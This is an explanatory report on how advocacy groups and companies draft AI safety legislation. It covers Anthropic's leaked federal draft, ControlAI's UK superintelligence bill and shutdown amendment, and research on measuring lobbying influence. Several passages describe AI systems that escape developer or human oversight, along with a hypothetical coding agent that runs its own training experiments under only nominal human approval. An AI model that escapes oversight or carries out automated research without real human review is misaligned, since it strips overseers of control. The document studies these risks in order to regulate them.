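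The letter describes to senators what a law should achieve but contains no statutory language. It doesn't define a frontier model or name the agency that should write the standards. This made it easier for Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and Encode to all sign it. Some signers may still have sent clauses to Senate offices privately.

Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety didn't produce a bill before the election. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the negotiations were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the arrival of the new Congress. The senators also had little time, since the House planned to meet for only one week before the election.

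### Anthropic's draft

Companies also write bills, sometimes less openly than the Center for AI Policy did. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The draft shared the FRONTIER Act's basic structure of outside evaluators and preemption, but made it harder for the government to stop a model.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the bill, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The expected harm had to exceed $1 billion in damage, or 50 deaths or serious injuries, and it had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

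These numbers resemble SB 53's, which help define the risks that a developer must plan for and disclose, but in Anthropic's draft they would limit when the government could act. If an evaluator found that an unreleased model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, California would expect the developer's safety framework to deal with that risk long before anyone tried it. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could argue that the danger wasn't imminent because nobody was yet planning an attack.

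The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would therefore have to assess highly technical evidence independently, possibly within days.

| | Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill | Senate talks, September 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
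|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Frontier AI Administration | The federal government, with details unsettled | A federal judge |
| Main test | Whether safeguards against catastrophe are adequate | Whether the model is unsafe | Whether a very large harm is foreseeable and imminent |
| If the two sides disagree | The developer gets no permit | The developer can challenge the block in court | The Commerce Department must win in court |

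Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it told the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how the public might suffer if the model stayed available. A sensible judge would probably consider both, but only the developer's lawyers would have explicit statutory language to cite.

Calvin also argued that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model. The bill would bar other federal agencies from suspending a model, and would bar state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. For example, New York's attorney general might no longer be able to seek an injunction under the RAISE Act.

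Bullock worried most about the evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own competence. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. As with Illinois's law, Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least troublesome audits. The federal version would be worse in one way, because it would displace state laws that might have corrected the problem.

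Purser objected that only Congress could strengthen the draft's rules, because the Commerce Department would have no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. The critic of the Center for AI Policy's bill had made a similar complaint about rigidity, but that bill at least let officials update the thresholds.

After the Fable episode, Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want a judge involved, since officials might use a broad blocking power to punish it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against the company more than it feared the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. But a bill could guard against arbitrary orders without the imminence test or the ban on deference. The Senate negotiators' version also lets the company go to court, by suing after the government acts.

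Hashim was scathing about the rest of the draft, but thought its provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research improved on the FRONTIER Act. Another strength was that it would require evaluators to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours.

Anthropic conceded some points within days. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other complaints, but he didn't promise to license the evaluators or lower the threshold for blocking a model. Public criticism from Encode, LawAI and others therefore won a promise to revise one part of the bill, and only because someone had leaked the text.

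### The next Congress

Congress had not set a federal standard by early December 2026. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, which Lawfare published on 7 December, said the midterm elections could bring one. It also said Democrats will control both chambers from January.

Bills that have not passed will lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January. If the FRONTIER Act is among them, a member will have to reintroduce it, and can change it first. Groups that want to keep stronger state laws may find the new committee chairs more sympathetic. These groups will also have new material to offer, including California's November recommendations on licensing evaluators.

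President Trump could still veto the resulting bill. In September he said that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a hint that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour a light-touch law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so even a Democratic Congress would need either the president's signature or many Republican votes.

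## How do groups bring bills to parliaments in Britain and the European Union?

British ministers have more control over bills than a US president, who can veto a bill but doesn't decide when Congress debates it. Ministers sit in Parliament, usually command a majority in its elected chamber, the House of Commons, and decide how the Commons spends most of its time. Backbenchers (ordinary MPs without ministerial posts) can introduce almost any bill but can rarely get the Commons to vote on it. Members of the European Parliament can't introduce most laws.

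A British drafting group that can't persuade ministers to adopt its bill has two main options. It can find a backbencher to introduce the bill, mostly to put pressure on ministers, or it can try to add a clause to a bill that ministers already want to pass. ControlAI has tried both with Alex Sobel.

### How private members' bills usually end

The Commons normally reserves only 13 Fridays in each session of about a year for private members' bills. The 20 MPs who win a ballot get first claim on those days. Sobel instead used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law at a busy time of the week. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his motion on Tuesday 8 September, after Treasury questions, an urgent question and two ministerial statements. The rule gave him a good slot for a speech but no time for a later debate. According to Parallel Parliament, a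 website that republishes parliamentary records, often only ballot bills get the chance to progress.

The second reading of Sobel's bill, the stage at which MPs debate a bill's principle, was due on Friday 13 November, but a date for second reading doesn't guarantee a debate. Bills far down a Friday's list usually come up after debating time has run out, and then a single objection, often from a government whip, is enough to stop them going forward that day. Westminster Brief has a transcript of a 2025 sitting in which members shouted "Object" to bill after bill, on subjects from inflation targets to proportional representation, and each bill had to wait for another Friday.

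ControlAI's bill would also need a minister's help because it would require public money, for example to pay inspectors, and only a minister can ask the Commons to approve that kind of spending.

Introducing a bill can still be worthwhile. MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Before introducing his bill, Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep."

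### Defining superintelligence by what it could do to the state

ControlAI's draft defines an AI system as superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Unlike SB 53, the draft has no computing threshold.

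This definition won't become outdated when training gets cheaper, and it describes the danger that ControlAI fears. But nobody can safely test whether a model could neutralise an army. Some of the verbs also cover much less than a takeover. A model that helped criminals evade surveillance would arguably "circumvent" the police, and lawyers could dispute whether the damage to national security was serious.

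The draft therefore relies heavily on "precursors", things developers need or achieve on the way to superintelligence. It divides them into resources, skills and accelerants.

| Precursor | What the Home Secretary would have to list | What the draft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power from specialised AI hardware | Make designated suppliers record who their customers are, how much they use and, if known, why |
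| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology, if the AI can do these independently | Make developers take precautions against improving these skills, and make deliberate improvement a crime |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Ban them |

A person who developed or deployed a superintelligent system could go to prison for life. An organisation could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined £2 billion, plus about £2.7 million for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to confiscate the model, its code and the hardware, and normally order them destroyed.

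The same penalties apply to automated AI research and to deliberately improving one of the listed skills, which makes the bill very broad. For example, a security firm might train an AI agent to break into its clients' networks so that the clients can fix the weaknesses. The clients' permission makes each break-in lawful, but the firm has still improved an AI's ability to hack independently, and good intentions are no defence under the draft. Britain's AI Security Institute might also break the ban if it trained a model to find out how dangerous it could become, because the ban applies to the government too.

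A developer could also commit the main offence through recklessness. A court deciding whether the developer had been reckless would consider any extra precautions the developer had taken, except those designed to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent its development. Years of research on controlling such a system would therefore not help the developer's defence. This exclusion follows from ControlAI's view that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.

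### Applying the draft to one model

Suppose a London company trains a new version of its coding agent. In a hacking test, the old version broke into 40 percent of the networks when given a one-line instruction, and the new version broke into 60 percent. The agent's hacking improved along with its programming, though the company wasn't trying to improve its hacking. The company also uses the agent to design and run training experiments for its successor. Assume that the draft has become law and that the Home Secretary has made all the necessary regulations.

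A prosecutor would struggle to convince a jury that the agent was superintelligent. Breaking into test networks doesn't prove that it could seriously damage national security by defeating the police or the army, and expert witnesses would probably disagree about what else it could do.

The charge of recklessly facilitating superintelligence would be stronger. The agent hacks "independently", because someone who types one line doesn't direct the important steps. Most experts would call the rise from 40 to 60 percent a meaningful increase, which is the draft's test for a material improvement. Because the improvement happened, the court would presume a substantial risk had existed. The verdict would then depend largely on whether the company had taken the precautions set by the Home Secretary, such as filtering hacking material out of the training data. If it hadn't, that could be enough to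 prove recklessness unless the company produced evidence to the contrary.

The agent's research would be lawful only if a person specified or approved its goals, designs and methods before "each material stage". The company would comply if an engineer approved every experiment in advance. If the agent instead chose experiments overnight and the engineer read the results in the morning, the company could face the same fine as for building a superintelligence, and the engineer could face life imprisonment.

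The draft doesn't define a material stage or require the approval to be careful. An engineer who clicked "approve" without reading anything might meet the requirement. ControlAI addressed this problem in the clause on skills, which disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the clause on automated research doesn't include those words.

The Home Secretary could act much faster than a court. The minister could issue an emergency direction to stop the company from using the agent for up to six months, and could then renew it. The minister would have to reasonably believe that the agent's hacking skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security, but the company needn't have broken any law. The draft gives the company no specific right of appeal, though it could presumably ask a court to review whether the minister had acted lawfully.

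The law would probably still apply if the company moved its computing to Texas but kept its researchers in London, because it covers projects where a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain. If the company moved the whole project abroad, the law wouldn't cover its development. This is a serious gap, since the ban is meant to protect Britain from a system that could attack it from anywhere. It helps explain why the draft also requires the government to seek a treaty and hold ministerial meetings at least twice a year.

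### What the draft leaves to ministers

The ban on superintelligence would start three months after the bill became law. The rules on precursors would have little effect until the Home Secretary made regulations listing them. The draft requires these regulations but sets no deadline, so a government that disliked the law could delay them. ControlAI did set a six-month deadline for two other sets of regulations, on whistleblowers and on developers who report their own accidents.

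The Home Secretary would also choose the precautions, the fines for ignoring them, and the suppliers that had to keep customer records. Most of these regulations would stand unless Parliament voted against them, but the minister could add a new skill or accelerant to the lists only after Parliament voted in favour. Before setting precautions, the minister would have to publish the evidence that they were adequate and no stricter than necessary. The minister would then have to review this assessment at least every six months.

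Delegating these decisions makes sense for a technology that changes quickly. But the strictness of the law would then depend heavily on ministers, and the current ones oppose the ban.

The version that ControlAI had online in May 2026 also contained some careless cross-references, as Nebraska's bill did. The clause on fines for ignoring the precautions cites section 13(7), which requires the minister to review the precautions, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence. A court might correct such an obvious slip, but judges are cautious about rewriting criminal law.

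### The text that Sobel introduced

An MP who uses the Ten Minute Rule needs only a title and a short summary of the bill's purpose, and the full text can come later. According to UK Parliament's page for an unrelated bill, the *Regulatory Impact Assessments Bill*, bills at an early stage often have no published text because drafting isn't finished.

ControlAI published its text by 7 September, the day before Sobel's speech. The available descriptions of his bill match it closely, with two small differences that don't change the meaning. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) calls it the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, omitting the word "Security" from ControlAI's title. Pinsent Masons quotes the definition of superintelligence with "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities". ControlAI may have revised the wording over the summer,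 or a journalist may have miscopied it. The May draft is good evidence of what Sobel proposed, but the exact wording MPs would debate may differ, and ControlAI may have corrected the cross-references.

### The earlier amendment on emergency shutdowns

Sobel's first attempt with ControlAI, the March amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, was much narrower. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven other MPs who supported it: seven from Labour, two from the Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent.

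A minister could order a shutdown only if an AI system had helped compromise an important network and the result threatened a catastrophe, such as large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and rehearse using it. In some cases they could ask the High Court to cancel the government's requirements or award compensation. ControlAI's later bill lacks these protections.

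ControlAI overstated the amendment when it said that the text "defines superintelligence". The phrase it quotes comes from a list of subjects for a government report every six months. One subject is AI systems that can escape human oversight and upend international stability, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". The shutdown powers don't depend on that description.

The powers might not cover the systems that worry ControlAI most. They apply to AI that is available to "a substantial number of individuals" in Britain or to essential services. They probably wouldn't apply to a model that escaped while a company was still training it or using it only in its own laboratory.

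The Commons considered the amendment on 16 June along with many others, including proposals to regulate food retailers and political parties, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in early September ministers were still exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems.

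The government then added its own clause to the same bill in October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. It could apply to developers anywhere in the world. If a British energy company used an American model, for example, the model's developer could count as one of its critical suppliers. The clause would let the state demand access to models, a power the AI Security Institute has always lacked.

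Smith objects that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament would have perhaps one day to examine it. The complaint is fair, and it shows how unequal the two routes are, since ministers could put a major new power before Parliament within days, while Sobel couldn't count on a debate. Smith also worries that developers will delay releasing their models in Britain, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had already delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases there compared with the United States. Those delays predate the clause, so they don't show how much more delay it would cause.

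ControlAI and Sobel had asked for emergency powers in this bill months earlier, so it is plausible that they had some influence. But ministers also had the summer's AI incidents to consider, and powers to inspect and test are different from a power to shut down.

### The letter and the government's answer

ControlAI had been building support before the bill. In January 2026 a Labour peer, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, opened a short debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence in the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected chamber. He began by thanking ControlAI for "the support it is giving me" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A debate like this can't change the law, but a minister has to answer it. By July more than 125 lawmakers backed the group's campaign to treat superintelligence as a security threat, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune named Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP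 who is now a peer, as the campaign's leader.

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were open to narrower measures against national security risks.

Three days later, the more than 70 MPs and peers who supported the bill sent their letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also included John McDonnell from the left of the Labour Party, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. The supporters also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement.

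The range of signatories was impressive, and so was getting them to support a specific criminal ban instead of a general statement. But the Commons alone has 650 members, and the peers who signed couldn't vote there, so the signatories could embarrass the government but didn't have enough votes to defeat it.

Ministers were moving towards more regulation for other reasons too. In July, when asked about AI legislation, a minister told the Lords about a planned "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of the AI Security Institute (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Asked about this in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security" (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). By October the government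 was presenting itself as a world leader on AI regulation but couldn't agree on how far the rules should go or which risks to address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

Burnham set out a clearer position on 30 November in a Prime Minister's Office statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. But Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham had indicated these international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

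Burnham therefore took up part of the letter's second request without supporting the bill. His warning about self-improving AI resembles ControlAI's argument for banning automated research. But a promise of human oversight would let companies continue that research under supervision, while ControlAI wants to stop them from building superintelligence. Burnham also wants an international agreement first, whereas ControlAI sees a British ban as the first step towards a treaty.

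### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a member of the House of Lords, has proposed a very different AI law. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26* (2025) describes it as his individual initiative. He may still have had outside advice, but nothing comparable to ControlAI's published draft links the bill to a drafting group.

Holmes wants to regulate AI across the economy. The first version of his bill, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* from the 2023–24 session, would have created a new regulator, the AI Authority. It also covered general principles, supervised trials of new products, "AI responsible officers" and the labelling of AI content. ControlAI's draft creates no new regulator and gives the powers to the Home Secretary, who could delegate enforcement to an existing public body.

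Holmes's bill would require much less of AI companies, but it has had no more success. He reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records no later stage in that session, which has since ended. Private members' bills normally lapse at the end of a session, and a moderate one can fail as easily as a radical one if the government won't give it time. In June 2026 Holmes was still asking for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill now", according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

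### Amending the EU's AI Act

An outside group has even less chance of getting its own bill before the European Parliament. With few exceptions, only the European Commission can propose a law, so a member of the Parliament who supported ControlAI's bill couldn't introduce it. The Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law, and so can a million citizens through a formal initiative, but the Commission can refuse. Once the Commission proposes a law, the Parliament and the Council, where national ministers meet, amend it and have to agree on a final text. Groups instead answer the Commission's consultations and send comments or suggested amendments to members and national governments.

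The Future of Life Institute lobbied to change the EU's AI Act. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI mainly according to its use, for example in hiring or policing, and had no specific rules for general-purpose systems. In a position paper that August, the institute urged legislators to cover them. In November Slovenia, which was leading the Council's negotiations, added a clause that largely exempted general-purpose systems, nearly the opposite of what the institute wanted. Later drafts added duties for these systems. The final Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models, which the EU AI Office now enforces.

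The institute asked for such rules early and the EU eventually adopted them, but that doesn't prove the institute caused the change. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators could hardly have ignored general-purpose AI after that. ChatGPT doesn't fully explain the change, because the Council had begun drafting duties for these systems earlier that year. The institute may have helped put the subject on the agenda, but the Commission, Parliament and Council decided what the rules would contain.

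## How much do outside drafters change what becomes law?

The EU might have regulated general-purpose AI even if the Future of Life Institute had never asked it to. The same doubt applies to every group that drafts or promotes a bill. To measure a group's influence, researchers would need to know what the law would have said without the group, which nobody can observe. They have to use partial substitutes, and most of the good ones come from fields with far more bills than AI safety has.

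### Why influence is hard to measure

Groups choose which legislators to help and which bills to work on. If a group approaches only legislators who already want to regulate AI, those legislators will introduce more AI bills than their colleagues even if the group's help is worthless. A sensible group also puts its effort into bills that have a chance of passing, so a high success rate may only show that the group is good at predicting which bills will pass.

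Bills change through amendments. One set of amendments to SB 53 added its safety plans, and another removed its audits. A group that wrote the whole first version of a bill could therefore have written very little of the final law. Counting how many of the group's words survive doesn't reliably measure its influence, because changing one threshold can matter more than many pages of definitions.

Several groups may also want the same clause. By late summer 2025, SB 53's sponsors, the governor's working group and Anthropic all favoured making developers disclose their safety practices. Each may have helped the clause pass, but it might have passed even if one of them had stayed silent.

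Much of the evidence comes from the participants, and a group that needs donations has a reason to present a law as its own victory, while a legislator has a reason to play down the group's part. Legislators may be right to worry about how outside help looks, since *Ghostwriting Legislation* (Kroeger, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which the public disapproved of legislators relying on outsiders to write laws.

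### What would count as evidence

| Evidence | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying registration | Encode and the Secure AI Project in Nebraska | Whether the group wrote anything |
| Official record of a bill's source | The three sponsors of SB 53 | Who wrote which clause |
| Matching text | The wording on deceptive AI in the Illinois, Nebraska and Utah bills | Who wrote it first |
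| A dated draft or email | A Wisconsin legislator's instructions to the drafting lawyers | Whether the legislator would have written something similar anyway |
| Comparison with bills or legislators that had no outside help | Studies of sponsored bills in California | Whether the two sets differed in some other way |

Evidence that an outside group wrote a bill can be direct. In March 2017 the office of Robin Vos, the speaker of the Wisconsin Assembly, emailed the legislature's lawyers a model bill on campus speech from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative group in Arizona, and asked them to have it "drafted as stated". Reporters from USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published the exchange in 2019 as part of a two-year investigation of copied bills. Vos's bill failed, but Wisconsin put its ideas into new university rules, so a researcher who counted only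 laws would have missed its influence.

An experiment would give the best evidence. A group that couldn't help every interested legislator at once could choose at random whom to help first, then compare the bills those legislators introduced with the bills introduced by those still waiting. Groups would be hard to persuade to do this, because some willing allies would have to wait, possibly for a whole session.

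### Do sponsored bills pass more often?

Outside drafters have a large effect on what becomes law in California. Kroeger found that 40 percent of bills had an outside sponsor, but these made up more than 60 percent of the bills that became law. A bill with an outside sponsor was therefore more than twice as likely to become law as one without.

To test whether sponsored bills were simply easier to pass, Kroeger matched them with unsponsored bills that were similar in length, urgency, local effect, number of cosponsors and whether the bill's author belonged to the majority party. Sponsored bills still passed about 40 percentage points more often. But many of the sponsors were state agencies or local governments, and for bills with at least one private sponsor, the advantage was only about 17 to 21 points. The exact sizes should be treated with some caution, because one version of the overall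 estimate is higher than the separate estimates for private and government sponsors, while an average of the two would fall between them. The estimate for private sponsors is still the relevant one for private groups like Encode.

Groups may pick the most capable legislators, so a second comparison follows the same Assembly members from term to term. Each additional sponsored bill a member introduced was associated with 0.57 more laws, compared with 0.16 for each additional unsponsored bill. Differences in general talent between members can't explain that gap. The choice of bills still could, because members may introduce their own bills to make a point and save the practical ones for sponsors who will help pass them.

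Hidden sponsors could distort all of these figures. If groups took their names off bills that looked likely to fail, sponsored bills would seem more successful than they were. Counts of sponsored bills also vary widely. The Sacramento Bee found sponsors on 27 percent of roughly 4,800 bills from 2011–12, in a story Lake Tahoe News reprinted as *Interest groups often write legislation* (2013).

To test whether hidden sponsorship could explain the result, Kroeger relabelled a random share of the failed, unsponsored Assembly bills as sponsored and ran the analysis again. Relabelling 15 percent of them cut the sponsors' advantage from 44 points to 28, and the advantage disappeared only at 50 percent. Some concealment is likely, but it is unlikely that half of the apparently unsponsored failures had a secret sponsor.

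The study can't show what happened to a bill's contents, so it would count SB 53 as a success for its sponsors whether Wiener had kept the audits or cut them. The matching also couldn't account for what the governor wanted, which decided whether SB 53 and SB 1047 became law.

Official bodies get their bills passed even more often than private sponsors do. Kroeger's *Bureaucrats as Lawmakers* (2020) tracked bills that agencies had requested in 11 states. These made up 9 percent of the bills introduced but 21 percent of the laws, so an agency's bill was about 2.7 times as likely to pass as any other. Committee chairs and members of the majority party, who are well placed to pass bills, introduced more of these bills. Many agency bills are probably routine corrections that nobody opposes. Even so, the pattern suggests that California's November recommendations are more likely to become law coming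 from a state agency than they would be in a group's model bill.

Federal agencies also draft model state acts, comment on pending bills and quietly advise governors' offices, according to an article by the legal scholar Adam Zimmerman, summarised in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*. So when several states pass the same clause, researchers can't assume that a private group supplied it.

### Help for legislators who already agree

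Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists mostly help legislators who share their aims, rather than buying votes or changing minds. They give these legislators policy information, political intelligence and labour. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a "matching grant", which adds to the recipient's own spending on a purpose without replacing it.

Suppose a legislator's office has 1,000 hours a year for developing bills, and a bill on frontier AI would take 400 of them. A drafting group offers to do 300 hours of the work, leaving the office with 100. A legislator who cares about AI, but not enough to give up 400 hours, will probably accept, while one who thinks the bill is a bad idea won't spend even 100 hours on it. The offer can therefore get the first legislator to take up the bill without changing anyone's opinion of it.

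If Hall and Deardorff are right, studies that look for changed votes will miss most of the groups' influence. It would be better to ask which bills legislators supported but would not have pursued without outside help. Their theory also explains why groups spend so much time with people who already agree with them. Legislators can also ask for this kind of help, and the Secure AI Project's spokesman said many had.

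Hertel-Fernandez tested a version of this theory on the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), using an internal scorecard of the ALEC model bills that each state enacted in 1995. States enacted 231 in total, with a median of three per state. Hertel-Fernandez compared the scorecard with a survey of state legislators from the same year. The statistical model predicted about 14 ALEC laws in a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy, and about two where they spent the most.

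Hertel-Fernandez studied 1,236 individual legislators in ten states, using the number of committee leadership posts each held as a rough measure of access to staff and expertise. ALEC models accounted for about 17 percent of the bills backed by members with no such post, and 7 percent for members with three or more. Among the most conservative members, the figures were 35 and 10 percent. Among the most liberal, having a post made no detectable difference.

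Hertel-Fernandez says these figures can't show whether legislators would have passed the same laws with more staff. The scorecard covers one year, and ALEC chose where to campaign. ALEC also had a reason to exaggerate, although Hertel-Fernandez matched nearly all the listed bills in the ten states to real ones. Kroeger, Alex Garlick and Paige Pellaton later ran a stronger test using Proposition 140, the 1990 ballot measure that imposed term limits on California's legislators and cut their budget. They concluded that a legislature's own capacity limits the influence of interest groups.

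AI safety bills haven't followed this pattern. The three frontier AI laws passed in California, New York and Illinois, which have some of the best-staffed legislatures in the country. If a shortage of staff mattered most, groups should have done best in states such as Utah, where legislators serve part-time. Legislators' sympathy for the bills may explain the difference. ALEC offered conservative legislators bills that their party and its donors liked, while Encode and the Secure AI Project offered Utah Republicans a bill that the White House opposed.

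### How software finds copied bills

The 2019 investigation is the largest of these studies' searches for copied bills. Its reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills from groups' websites, news stories and interviews, then used software to compare them with nearly a million bills introduced between 2010 and October 2018. They found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from a model bill, and more than 2,100 of those had become law.

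About 1 percent of the bills searched were copies, and about a fifth of those copies passed. Without the rate for ordinary bills in the same states and years, that passage rate doesn't show whether copying helped.

According to the Center for Public Integrity, the software first checked whether a model bill and an actual bill shared a keyword, such as "guns". It then reduced each word to its root, so that "walks" and "walking" both became "walk", and looked for any run of six or more words that appeared in both texts. If it found one, it scored the pair out of 100, based on the length of the longest shared run and the number of shared runs of at least five and at least ten words. The reporters counted a bill as copied if it scored 80 or more.

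An invented clause on incident reporting shows what this method can and can't detect.

| Text | Longest run shared with the model |
|---|---|
| Model: "A large developer shall report any critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours." | |
| Bill A: "Large developers shall report each critical safety incident to the office within 15 days." | Seven words |
| Bill B: "A company covered by this act must notify the department of a serious AI accident in three days." | One word |

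Bill A passes the six-word test because it repeats everything from "critical" to "within", while Bill B fails. But Bill B keeps the model text's 72-hour deadline, written as three days, and Bill A gives developers 15 days. A group that cared mainly about fast reporting would much prefer Bill B, even though the software missed it.

A bill needs a lot of copied text to score 80, so one copied sentence wouldn't be enough. The reporters chose this strict threshold to avoid false accusations, and they estimated that another 10,000 bills below it were probably copies too, so their total is best read as a minimum.

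Other software tolerates small edits. The Legislative Influence Detector, built by the data scientist Joe Walsh, uses the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare genetic sequences. The algorithm adds points for matching words, subtracts points for mismatches, and looks for the stretch with the highest total. If a match earns two points and a mismatch loses one, the seven-word run in Bill A scores 14. Extending the stretch back to "large" adds four matches and one mismatch, where "any" has become "each", which raises the total to 21. Changing a few words no longer hides the copying, but the software would still miss Bill B.

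Some legislators disguise their sources. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, fondly recalled taking ideas home from ALEC meetings when he was a state legislator. He said he would "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine,'" in a remark quoted by Hertel-Fernandez. Others don't know the source themselves. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, and 20 said they didn't know where the text came from or claimed to have written at least part of it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, was stunned to learn that he had put his name to 72 such bills, though he was the main sponsor of only one.

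The software also needs a published model bill. It could compare any bill with the Center for AI Policy's Responsible AI Act or ControlAI's draft, which are both public, but it couldn't detect the edits that three congressional offices accepted from the Center for AI Policy, because outsiders don't know which bills were edited. The Illinois, Nebraska and Utah texts all contain the seven-word phrase "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which would pass the six-word test. The software would then link the three bills without identifying who had supplied the phrase.

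Even a law that matches a model bill exactly may change little in practice. The most successful model bill in the investigation was the Goldwater Institute's "Right to Try" bill, which lets terminally ill patients try drugs that regulators haven't fully approved. It passed in 41 states and then in Congress, but it seems to have had much less effect on medicine. Patients had been able to get such drugs since the 1970s, and the Food and Drug Administration was already approving more than 90 percent of requests. By 2019 the institute could point to two patients who had used the new law, plus a Texas doctor's trial with 200.

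Frontier AI laws could have the same weakness. Anthropic says SB 53 mostly formalised existing practice, so the law may have changed little at Anthropic. It could matter more at a company that had been doing less.

### Counting ControlAI's signatures

No comparable research exists on the influence of AI safety groups. The most detailed attempt to assess it is a 2026 study of ControlAI by lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a community that works with the group. The study covers one part of ControlAI's work, persuading British politicians to sign its statement on binding AI regulation. ControlAI began this work in December 2024 with about three advisers and no parliamentary contacts. Sixteen months later, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern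 Ireland.

lgonza compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns, chosen for their variety, and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. The campaign compares less well if only MPs are counted.

| Campaign and aim | Supporters | Length | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: binding AI regulation | 93 MPs and peers, 32 devolved members | 16 months | About 35 |
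| Zero Hour: a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs, 54 peers | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge: a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months | About 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask: a climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | About 118 |

By this measure, ControlAI was level with Zero Hour and well behind the other two. Its lead over Zero Hour came from peers and devolved politicians, who can't vote in the Commons. ControlAI also gained fewer MPs per parliamentary employee than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge, though both could draw on public campaigns that are not counted in staff numbers.

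Comparing these rates isn't entirely fair to ControlAI either. The People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, a sympathetic press, and a poll showing that 61 percent of the public already agreed with it. ControlAI was asking politicians about a danger many had never heard of. The comparison also omits obscure campaigns that failed, so coming near the middle of this set would still be impressive.

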